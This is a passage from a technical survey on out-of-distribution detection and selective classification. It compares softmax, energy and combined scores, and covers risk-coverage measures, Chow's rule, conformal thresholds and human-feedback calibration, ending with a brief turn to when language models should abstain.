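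A third position is failure detection. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a detector should accept a picture if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) apply a similar standard in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, where they reject pictures that lie far from the training data and measure how much this raises accuracy on the rest.

In the full-spectrum test, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary pictures to 54.4% on the combined set, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the altered pictures correctly. A detector that accepted all the altered pictures would let through many wrong labels, while one that flagged them all would discard the roughly one-third that were labelled correctly.

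Yang and colleagues set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many images the classifier had labelled correctly were also rejected.

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy score | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |

These pictures show known objects that the classifier labels correctly, so rejecting them is a mistake whether a detector is meant to flag only unknown objects or only the classifier's errors. Only the second kind of detector should flag a known object that the classifier gets wrong. The following invented example compares two detectors, P and Q, on the same classifier.

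| Input | Classifier's answer | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | right | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clear dog | right | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Drawing of a cat | right | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Blurred dog | wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fox | wrong (new class) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Teapot | wrong (new class) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Whether P or Q is the better detector depends on what a detector should flag. If it should never flag a known object, the first four inputs should score above the last two. Q gets all eight of these pairs right, while P gets seven, an AUROC of 87.5%, because it ranks the blurred dog below the fox. If a detector should flag wrong answers instead, the first three inputs should score above the last three. P gets all nine of these pairs right, while Q gets eight, an AUROC of 89%, because it ranks the blurred dog above the drawing.

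Park and colleagues think the right response depends on the application. A hospital would want to know if an X-ray is unusually bright, so that staff could adjust the machine. An online image classifier can't control which pictures people upload, so it may do better to tolerate the variation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of shift instead of a single yes-or-no flag. A system could then remove the noise from a picture of a dog and classify it again, but send a picture of a fox to a person.

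## Should a system abstain on unfamiliar inputs or on likely errors?

A system that abstains to avoid wrong answers should abstain on both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, since it can mislabel familiar inputs too. But scores that are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs are often worse at detecting errors on familiar ones. Adding a second clear cat, with logits 8, 1 and 0, to the running example shows this conflict.

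| Input | MSP | Energy score | To flag only unfamiliar inputs | To avoid wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat | 0.999 | 9.00 | accept | answer |
| Second clear cat | 0.999 | 8.00 | accept | answer |
| B, striped cloth | 0.999 | 4.00 | flag | abstain |
| C, curled-up cat | 0.55 | 8.60 | accept | abstain |

Input C is familiar, but "cat" and "dog" are almost equally likely labels for it, so abstaining on it makes sense. The MSP flags C but not B. The energy score flags B but ranks C above the second clear cat, so any threshold that rejects C also rejects that cat, which the classifier labels easily.

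### Coverage and selective risk

Selective classification is classification with the option of declining to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Any label given to an unfamiliar input counts as wrong. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

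In the invented example below, a classifier labels six of ten inputs correctly. It mislabels two familiar inputs, and the other two are unfamiliar. In each row, the threshold is just low enough for the classifier to answer one more input than in the row above.

| Inputs answered | Added by MSP | Selective risk | Added by energy score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
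| 2 | correct | 0% | correct | 0% |
| 3 | correct | 0% | familiar error | 33% |
| 4 | correct | 0% | correct | 25% |
| 5 | unfamiliar | 20% | familiar error | 40% |
| 6 | correct | 17% | correct | 33% |
| 7 | correct | 14% | correct | 29% |
| 8 | familiar error | 25% | unfamiliar | 38% |
| 9 | unfamiliar | 33% | correct | 33% |
| 10 | familiar error | 40% | unfamiliar | 40% |

The energy score is far better than the MSP at detecting unfamiliar inputs here, with an AUROC of 94% against 69%. But its AURC is worse, at 0.271 compared with 0.149 for the MSP. Papers usually multiply AURC by 1,000, which gives 271 and 149. On that scale, even a perfect ranking would score 113, because the classifier has no correct answer for four of the inputs.

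Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. With ten inputs, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs instead of only the answered ones, so the same two errors add 0.10 and 0.01. The MSP still does better in the example, but by less (0.12 against 0.18). Switching measures changed the ranking of methods on five of six real datasets.

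### Chow's rule

If the class probabilities are known, a simple rule from 1957 gives the best threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. The expected cost of answering is the probability of being wrong, so Chow's rule is to abstain when

$$1 - \max_i p_i > c$$

With $c = 0.1$, this is the same as an MSP threshold of 0.9. For the curled-up cat, answering has an expected loss of 0.45, so the system should abstain.

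For the striped cloth, the formula gives an expected cost of 0.001, when the real cost is 1, because softmax probabilities leave out the chance of a new class. If the input belongs to a known class with probability $q$, the probability of a wrong answer is

$$1 - q\,\max_i p_i$$

With $q = 0.02$, the expected loss from labelling the cloth rises to 0.98. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a classifier trained with an extra class for outliers would ideally assign each known class the probability $q\,p_i$, so Chow's rule would then work. But $q$ would depend on the outliers used in training.

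Without $q$, the MSP can be uninformative. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the known classes are all equally likely. For example, if one input has a 1% chance of belonging to a new class, another has a 97% chance, and three known classes share the rest equally, the MSP is one third for both inputs.

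### Better at unfamiliar inputs, worse at errors

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) measured separately how well scores reject unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. They trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the network labelled correctly. The table shows how many misclassified and unfamiliar images each threshold accepted. The near-OOD images came from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 used for training.

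| Score | Familiar images labelled wrongly | Unfamiliar images, mean of nine datasets | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% |

Using the energy score, the system accepted fewer unfamiliar images on average, but more near-OOD images and many more images the network misclassified. Both increases make the score worse for a system meant to avoid wrong answers.

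An ordinary OOD test can even reward a score for ranking misclassified familiar images higher, because it counts every familiar image as one to accept. This happened when the unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist. The energy score separated them from all familiar images better than the MSP did, but it was no better at separating them from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 94.1% against the MSP's 94.2%. Most of the familiar images that the MSP ranked too low for the OOD test were ones the network had misclassified.

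The better score overall depends on the inputs. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of unfamiliar images and the penalty for accepting them. The MSP did best when errors on familiar images accounted for most of the risk. The energy score and ViM overtook it on far-OOD images as the share or penalty increased, but never on unfamiliar images closer to ImageNet.

### Benchmarks that count both kinds of failure

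Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that if the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes, tests should measure how well a method catches them. They trained networks on six datasets, including wildlife camera pictures (iWildCam). The test inputs were familiar images, corrupted images, and images of unseen subtypes of known classes or of new classes. The table gives some AURCs, multiplied by 1,000, for their convolutional networks.

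| Training data | Test inputs | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Familiar | 62.3 | 90.2 |
| iWildCam | Familiar and withheld classes | 217 | 240 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 289 | 312 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar and CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar and Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 |
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar and SVHN | 429 | 421 |

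The maximum logit performed best only in some of the tests with new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues had removed the familiar images that the network misclassified, so ranking such images highly could not worsen the maximum logit's result. They conclude that no method they tested beat the simple softmax scores across the whole range of failures.

The MSP is worse at detecting errors when a computer rounds high probabilities to exactly 1. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit precision to 64-bit raised its AUROC for this task from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before applying the softmax also reduces the rounding.

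*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) combines familiar, near-OOD and far-OOD images in one test. The ImageNet version uses ResNet-152s trained on 200 classes. The near-OOD images come from 200 related classes, and the far-OOD images show food, scenes and assorted objects.

| Method | AURC, familiar images only | AURC, all images |
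|---|---|---|
| MSP | 42 | 586 |
| ODIN | 45 | 590 |
| ReAct | 67 | 618 |
| Ensemble of five networks, MSP | 30 | 570 |

ReAct detected unfamiliar scenes and objects better than the MSP, but was worse at detecting food, near-OOD images and the network's own errors. The differences in the last column look small partly because more than three quarters of the images were unfamiliar, so even a perfect ranking would have scored about 510. The ensemble did best in both columns, helped by its higher accuracy (84.3%, against 81.1% for a single network).

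Newer tests show the same conflict. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet mixed with OpenOOD's unfamiliar images. The MSP had the best AURC (lower is better), at 241 with near-OOD images and 98 with far-OOD images, followed by the maximum logit (303 and 157) and the energy score (356 and 214). With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, however, the energy score was almost level with the MSP on near-OOD images (206 against 203) and better on far-OOD images (346 against 368). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise describes the rankings of such scores as unstable across datasets, networks and training methods.

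### Using two scores

A system can use a separate score for each aim. In the first table of this section, a system that requires an MSP of at least 0.9 and an energy score of at least 6 accepts the two clear cats and rejects the cloth and the curled-up cat.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of double threshold, always pairing the MSP with a second score. On ImageNet, adding the energy score barely changed the MSP's AURC. Adding the Mahalanobis score lowered it from 241 to 226 with near-OOD images and from 98 to 77 with far-OOD ones.

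These figures are a best case, because the calculation uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, so the result can't be worse than with one threshold. In a fairer trial, the researchers chose thresholds for the MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if the system answers most familiar inputs correctly and gives few wrong answers. The F1 score was 26.0 with the MSP and ReAct together, 24.4 with the MSP alone and 24.9 with ReAct alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits, it would have been 31.9, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than combining the MSP with ReAct.

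SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, merges two scores into one. The first, $S_1$, is a softmax score such as the MSP. The second, $S_2$, should be lower for unfamiliar inputs but need not say anything about errors. One choice is the residual from ViM, with its sign reversed, which falls as the activations depart from the directions common in training. The combined score is

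$$S = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$. With the MSP, the first bracket is one minus the top probability, which is the estimated chance of an error. The second bracket multiplies this by a penalty for unfamiliarity. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar data, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so SIRC needs no unfamiliar examples. The penalty is then 1.05 for an input with an average $S_2$, 2 for one that is three standard deviations below average, and 21 for one that is six below.

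SIRC therefore ranks most of the familiar inputs almost exactly as the MSP does. In the ResNet-50 test, SIRC with the residual accepted 52.1% of the network's errors, the same as the MSP, but it accepted 35.0% of unfamiliar images, compared with the MSP's 43.3%. It did not help with near-OOD images, of which it accepted 60.0%.

SIRC multiplies the estimated error by the penalty, which also limits how much it can correct for confident mistakes. The cloth's estimated error is only 0.001, so a penalty of 21 raises its score to about 0.02, far below the 0.47 of an average-looking curled-up cat. SIRC would rank the cloth as low as that cat only if the cloth's $S_2$ were about nine standard deviations below average.

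### The optimal rule for both aims

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best possible rule by comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of abstaining on a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. A wrong answer on a familiar input costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$, which fixes the scale by making the three costs add up to one. The system should abstain when

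$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_i p_i\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is the probability of mislabelling the input if it is familiar, times the penalty for that error. The second is the penalty for answering an unfamiliar input, times the ratio of the input's density under unfamiliar data to its density under familiar data. The right-hand side is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule with a threshold of $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. If errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, the decision depends only on the density ratio.

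The table applies the rule with $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, so an error on a familiar input incurs a loss of 0.6. The density ratios are invented.

| Input | One minus top probability | Density ratio | First term | Second term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | answer |
| C, curled-up cat | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.273 | abstain |
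| B, striped cloth | 0.001 | 50 | 0.001 | 15 | 15.001 | abstain |
| Slightly odd, slightly unclear cat | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | abstain |

The sum of the two terms is large enough to reject the last input, although neither term is on its own. Two separate thresholds of 0.1, one for each term, would accept it. In SIRC, the cloth's high softmax probability nearly cancels the second term. It can't do so here because this rule adds the terms instead of multiplying them.

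To apply the rule exactly, a developer has to know the true class probabilities for familiar inputs, the costs and the density ratio. The softmax can estimate the class probabilities if it is well calibrated. The value of $c_{\text{out}}$ also has to reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are, because the density ratio does not. The ratio is the hardest of these to determine because it depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

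One way around this is to replace the ratio with an existing OOD score. Narasimhan and colleagues used the residual score for a large ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured the average loss on accepted inputs over all abstention rates.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | SIRC with residual | Optimal rule with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
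| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The formula is optimal only with the right ratio. On Textures and ImageNet-O, adding a poor substitute for that ratio did more harm than multiplying by it, which is what SIRC does. In the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues, both the additive method and SIRC did slightly worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) alone.

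The other way is to learn the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use. A network learns to distinguish these inputs from the training data, and a correction accounts for the familiar inputs among them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Textures as the unfamiliar data, this lowered the average cost from the MSP's 0.402 to 0.218, even though only a tenth of the collected images were unfamiliar. The gains were less reliable when the unfamiliar images in the test came from a different source than the collected ones. On SVHN, the cost fell only from 0.318 to 0.289, while the version that used the residual instead of collected images reached 0.204.

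*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues to this combined task, so without assumptions about the data, familiar data alone are not enough here either. The paper also derives a version of the rule in which the developer fixes the minimum share of familiar inputs to accept. This version still uses a weighted sum of error probability and density ratio, but the weights don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which a developer rarely knows and which can change over time.

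## Can an abstention threshold be set without seeing unfamiliar inputs?

A developer can use familiar inputs alone to set a threshold that limits how many familiar inputs the system rejects, but can't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs it will catch.

The usual method, which works with any score, is to score familiar inputs held out from training and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. But published results often take a shortcut. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) notes that a popular benchmark sets the threshold on the familiar test images themselves, so exactly 5% of them fall below it. A deployed system has to set its threshold before its inputs arrive, so the share of familiar inputs it rejects may differ from 5%.

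### Making the 5% exact

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on how often the system rejects familiar inputs. Suppose a developer scores 999 familiar calibration inputs and has the system abstain on any new input that scores below the 50th smallest. If a new familiar input's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, the system has a 50 in 1,000, or 5%, chance of rejecting it. The chance is lower if some scores tie. For $n$ calibration scores and a target rejection rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

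Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express the same rule as a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores no higher than } S(x)}{n+1}$$

The system abstains when $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. A p-value of 0.03 means 29 of the 999 calibration inputs scored no higher than the new one.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but calibration pictures taken in summer and new ones taken in winter may not. The developer also can't use the calibration inputs to build the score, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) states. A network is often more confident about pictures it has trained on, so calibrating on them would set the threshold too high.

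The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. For any one set, the true rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. The rate lies between about 3.9% and 6.2% for nine sets in ten, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of all sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) suggests that the average may satisfy someone who runs many separate applications, while a developer committed to one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee. That developer could use the 39th smallest score instead of the 50th, which lowers the average rate to 3.9% and keeps the true rate at or below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets.

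### Why the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs

Suppose calibration gives an MSP threshold of 0.6. At one site, every unfamiliar input resembles the striped cloth and has an MSP of 0.999, so the system accepts them all. At another, every unfamiliar input has an MSP of 0.4, so the system flags them all. The familiar inputs, the threshold and the 5% guarantee are the same at both sites, and mixing the two kinds of unfamiliar input could produce any acceptance rate in between. A guarantee based only on familiar inputs therefore can't rule out any acceptance rate for unfamiliar inputs, from 0% to 100%.

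Magesh and colleagues likewise say that no guarantee on detection is possible without prior information about the unfamiliar inputs. For the same reason, two robotics papers that use conformal thresholds, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), limit their guarantees to false alarms on familiar situations. This argument concerns only the threshold for a given score, while the learnability results of Fang and colleagues also cover the choice of score.

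The share of unfamiliar inputs accepted varies widely across OOD datasets, as ODIN's results showed. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that the 95% recipe accepts between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark.

Some benchmarks obscure the problem by using a different threshold for each OOD dataset, as OpenOOD v1.5 does with its reversed FPR95. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) objects that a deployed system needs a single threshold for all inputs.

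### Most alarms can be false

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 50%. The system flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs (5%) and 50 of the 100 unfamiliar ones (50%). Only 50 of the 545 alarms, about 9%, are correct, and the system misses the other 50 unfamiliar inputs.

If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, $d$ the share of those that the system flags, and $\alpha$ the share of familiar inputs that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

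$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

| Inputs that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 495 | 50 | 9% |
| 1% | 100% | 495 | 100 | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 450 | 500 | 53% |

In the third row, the detector catches every unfamiliar input, but five out of six alarms are still false because the recipe flags 5% of familiar inputs by design.

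A developer can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, to a chosen level $\alpha$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and flags the $i$ inputs with the lowest p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate when the p-values are conformal.

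The procedure needs a large calibration set when unfamiliar inputs are rare. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with a target of 10%, a p-value of 0.001 qualifies only if $i$ is at least 100. So the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 100, and only 100 are unfamiliar in this example. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) develops a version that can also learn from labelled outliers and the unlabelled test batch. Limiting false discoveries doesn't guarantee that the system catches any given share of unfamiliar inputs.

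### How well a threshold holds up

The limit on false alarms can also fail if new familiar inputs differ from the calibration data. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calibrated detectors on training data in 96 settings that covered images, text and documents. The detectors were set to flag 10% of familiar inputs but flagged 19.4% of those in the test data, even without any change of camera, hospital or season. Calibrating on held-out test data gave 10.0%. Shifting the average of the features didn't help, because their spread had changed between the training and test data.

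Covariate shift can raise the false-alarm rate too, as the ImageNet-OOD tests showed with artistic renditions of familiar objects.

A change in the mix of familiar classes can alone change the false-alarm rate. Suppose a threshold rejects 1% of cats and 9% of dogs. If the two are equally common, it rejects 5% of familiar inputs, as intended. If nine inputs in ten are dogs, it rejects 8.2%, even though the cats and dogs themselves look the same as before. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that maximum logits were similarly uneven across classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In simulations, the false-alarm rate moved further from 5% as the mix of classes became less like the original.

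Their remedy is a separate 95% threshold for each predicted class, which kept the false-alarm rate much steadier. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does the same for microscope images of tissue. With a single threshold set to accept 99% of all scores, the detector rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant share of the known abnormalities, which such a system is meant to find. However, separate thresholds require calibration data for every class. A conformal threshold at 5% needs at least 19 examples per class, and with only 19 it is the lowest score among them.

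Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, studied how much a detector's decisions depend on which familiar examples the developer happened to collect. Their detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest class average, and adds a penalty for inputs close to the centre of all the data. They redrew the reference examples 200 times with replacement, keeping the number in each class fixed, and recorded the standard deviation of each input's score. They call this the verdict instability, $T$. Leaving out the penalty, it is approximately

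$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of reference examples in the nearest class and $\sigma$ is how widely that class spreads in the direction of the input. The full formula explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in instability on four image datasets. With a quarter as many examples per class, $T$ should double, and on ImageNet it rose by a factor of 1.96.

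If the score varies like a bell curve, the chance that a decision at threshold $t$ would flip is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|S(x)-t|}{T(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For an input 0.2 away from the threshold with a $T$ of 0.1, the chance is 2.3%. With a quarter as many reference examples, $T$ becomes 0.2 and the chance rises to 16%.

Lee and Kang tested whether abstaining on low-scoring inputs removes the least stable decisions. They abstained on up to half of the inputs and measured the average instability of the rest. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the remaining decisions were slightly less stable than after random abstention, by 2.0% and 3.0% with the energy score and by 2.3% and 1.9% with the MSP. Very unfamiliar inputs tend to lie in directions where the familiar classes vary little, so their scores hardly move when the reference examples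 change. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with classes of very different sizes, the remaining decisions were more stable than after random abstention, by 14.3% with the energy score and 6.8% with the MSP.

These results don't show how far an MSP or energy threshold would move with different data, because Lee and Kang used those scores only to choose which inputs to drop and measured instability on the distance-based detector. A stable decision can also be wrong, as when a detector accepts the striped cloth after every redraw.

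### Synthetic outliers

Developers can estimate how many unfamiliar inputs will pass by creating artificial ones. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates images close to the boundary of the familiar data, where detection is hardest. A developer could set the threshold so that only 5% of these images pass, but the 5% limit would apply to real unfamiliar inputs only if they score no higher than the artificial ones.

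Real outlier collections have the same weakness, as the tuning of ODIN showed. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that a collection chosen for convenience may not represent the inputs a system later receives. They tune a detector's settings using only the classifier's training data. This worked better than simpler approaches for detectors with many settings and about as well for detectors with few. Better settings can improve the ranking but don't provide the missing guarantee.

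### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Inputs that arrive during use are unlabeled, but they show what the system faces. Some detectors store the inputs that look most unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. Balachandran found that these detectors can mistakenly store familiar inputs, because some inputs look the most unusual even in a batch with no unfamiliar ones. Similar inputs then look less familiar, so the detector stores more of them. When at most 10% of inputs were unfamiliar and they arrived in bursts, familiar inputs made up more than 90% of the store, and the AUROC fell by 16 points on average.

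Balachandran's alternative recalibrates the threshold but not the score. Suppose the system may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs, and at most 20% of incoming inputs are unfamiliar. Of 10,000 inputs, at least 8,000 are then familiar, so the system can flag the 800 lowest-scoring inputs and stay within the limit even if all 800 are familiar. The method estimates the upper bound on the unfamiliar share from the inputs themselves and adds a margin for sampling error. In the tests where the familiar data had drifted, it flagged 4.2% of familiar inputs on average. It typically caught about two thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set with perfect knowledge.

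Part of that loss is unavoidable. Imagine 1,000 inputs, 50 of which are unfamiliar but score exactly like the 95 most unusual familiar ones. The system sees 145 unusual inputs. It would see the same thing if all 1,000 were familiar and unusual ones had simply become more common, and in that case a 10% limit would let it flag only 100. Without labels it can't tell the two situations apart, so it can flag at most 100 of the 145 and catches on average 69% of the unfamiliar ones. Balachandran proves the general form of this limit:

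$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

It applies when the unfamiliar inputs are this hard to distinguish. If they score lower than any familiar input, a system can do better.

### Several scores at once

Different scores miss different inputs, so a system could abstain when any one of several scores is low. But if each of five independent scores rejects 5% of familiar inputs, together they reject 23%. Magesh and colleagues correct for this with a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They compute a conformal p-value for each of the $K$ scores, sort them, and flag the input if, for any $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most

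$$\frac{i\,\alpha}{K(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}$$

The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores. The constant $\epsilon$ makes the limit on false alarms hold with high probability for the developer's own calibration set, if that set is large enough. With five scores, $\epsilon = 1$ and a 10% target, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0044 to flag an input, unless several p-values are low together.

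They combined the energy score with distances and other statistics from several layers of the network. The table shows the range of detection rates over four OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 networks, with false alarms held at 10%.

| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| Mahalanobis score, last hidden layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| All scores combined | 97–98% | 95–98% |

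The combination was much more consistent, but the four datasets contained house numbers, scenes and general ImageNet pictures, and none was a near-OOD set like CIFAR-100. Magesh and colleagues also ran the energy score at a temperature of 100, which may have weakened it, because Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse at high temperatures. The method still can't detect an unfamiliar input whose scores all look ordinary.

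### Learning the threshold from human feedback

To limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass, Vishwakarma and colleagues have people label some of the inputs their system receives during use. A developer can't limit that share with familiar data alone.

1. At first, send every input to an expert, who says whether it is familiar.
2. Use the labelled unfamiliar inputs to estimate what share of them would pass at each possible threshold, and add a margin for uncertainty.
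3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.
4. From then on, send the expert every input below the threshold and a random 20% of those above it, and keep updating the threshold.

Through random checks, the expert finds unfamiliar inputs that the system would otherwise accept. The expert sees only a fifth of these inputs, so each one found counts five times in the estimate.

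The main drawback is the wait before the system can accept anything by itself. In simulations with artificial scores, this took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were unfamiliar and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases, and at the rates in between, about 354 of the inputs were unfamiliar. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, as in the base-rate example, experts would have to label roughly 35,000 inputs first.

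The threshold also can't improve how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Once the threshold is set to let through a given share of unfamiliar inputs, that separation determines the share of familiar inputs rejected. With the simulated scores, even the ideal threshold would reject about 11% of familiar inputs.

Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, therefore use the expert's labels to update the score as well as the threshold. They train a small network on the classifier's penultimate activations to separate familiar inputs from the unfamiliar ones found so far. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the system accepted fewer than 5% of unfamiliar inputs as long as their source stayed the same. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted far more familiar inputs than a system that updated only the threshold.

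Both guarantees assume that the expert's labels are correct and that the kinds of unfamiliar input don't change. The experiments also used smaller margins than the proofs require. When Yamada and colleagues switched the unfamiliar inputs from far-OOD to near-OOD images, more than 5% passed until the system had collected enough new labels. After another switch, from scenes to CIFAR-100, the retrained score at first let through more unfamiliar inputs than the fixed score, because it had specialised in scenes. Using only recent labels speeds up the adjustment, but it leaves fewer labels for each estimate, so the margin stays wider and the system rejects more familiar inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested a more cautious system that discards its old labels when it detects a change and goes back to sending every input to the expert.

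## Do the same scores tell a language model when not to answer?

The same scores are somewhat useful for deciding when a language model should not answer. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the softmax probability of its answer tends to be higher if the answer is right, so a system can use it to decide when to abstain. These probabilities are a weaker guide for longer answers. There is also much less evidence on whether they detect unfamiliar inputs, because most tests on language models measure wrong answers instead.

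A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The model then adds one token to the text and repeats. A developer can therefore compute the MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score at every step, but has to combine 50 values of each to score a whole answer of 50 tokens.

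Different wordings can also mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France might split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The", as in "The capital is Paris". The MSP is then low even though the answer isn't in doubt, as when a classifier splits its probability between breeds of dog.

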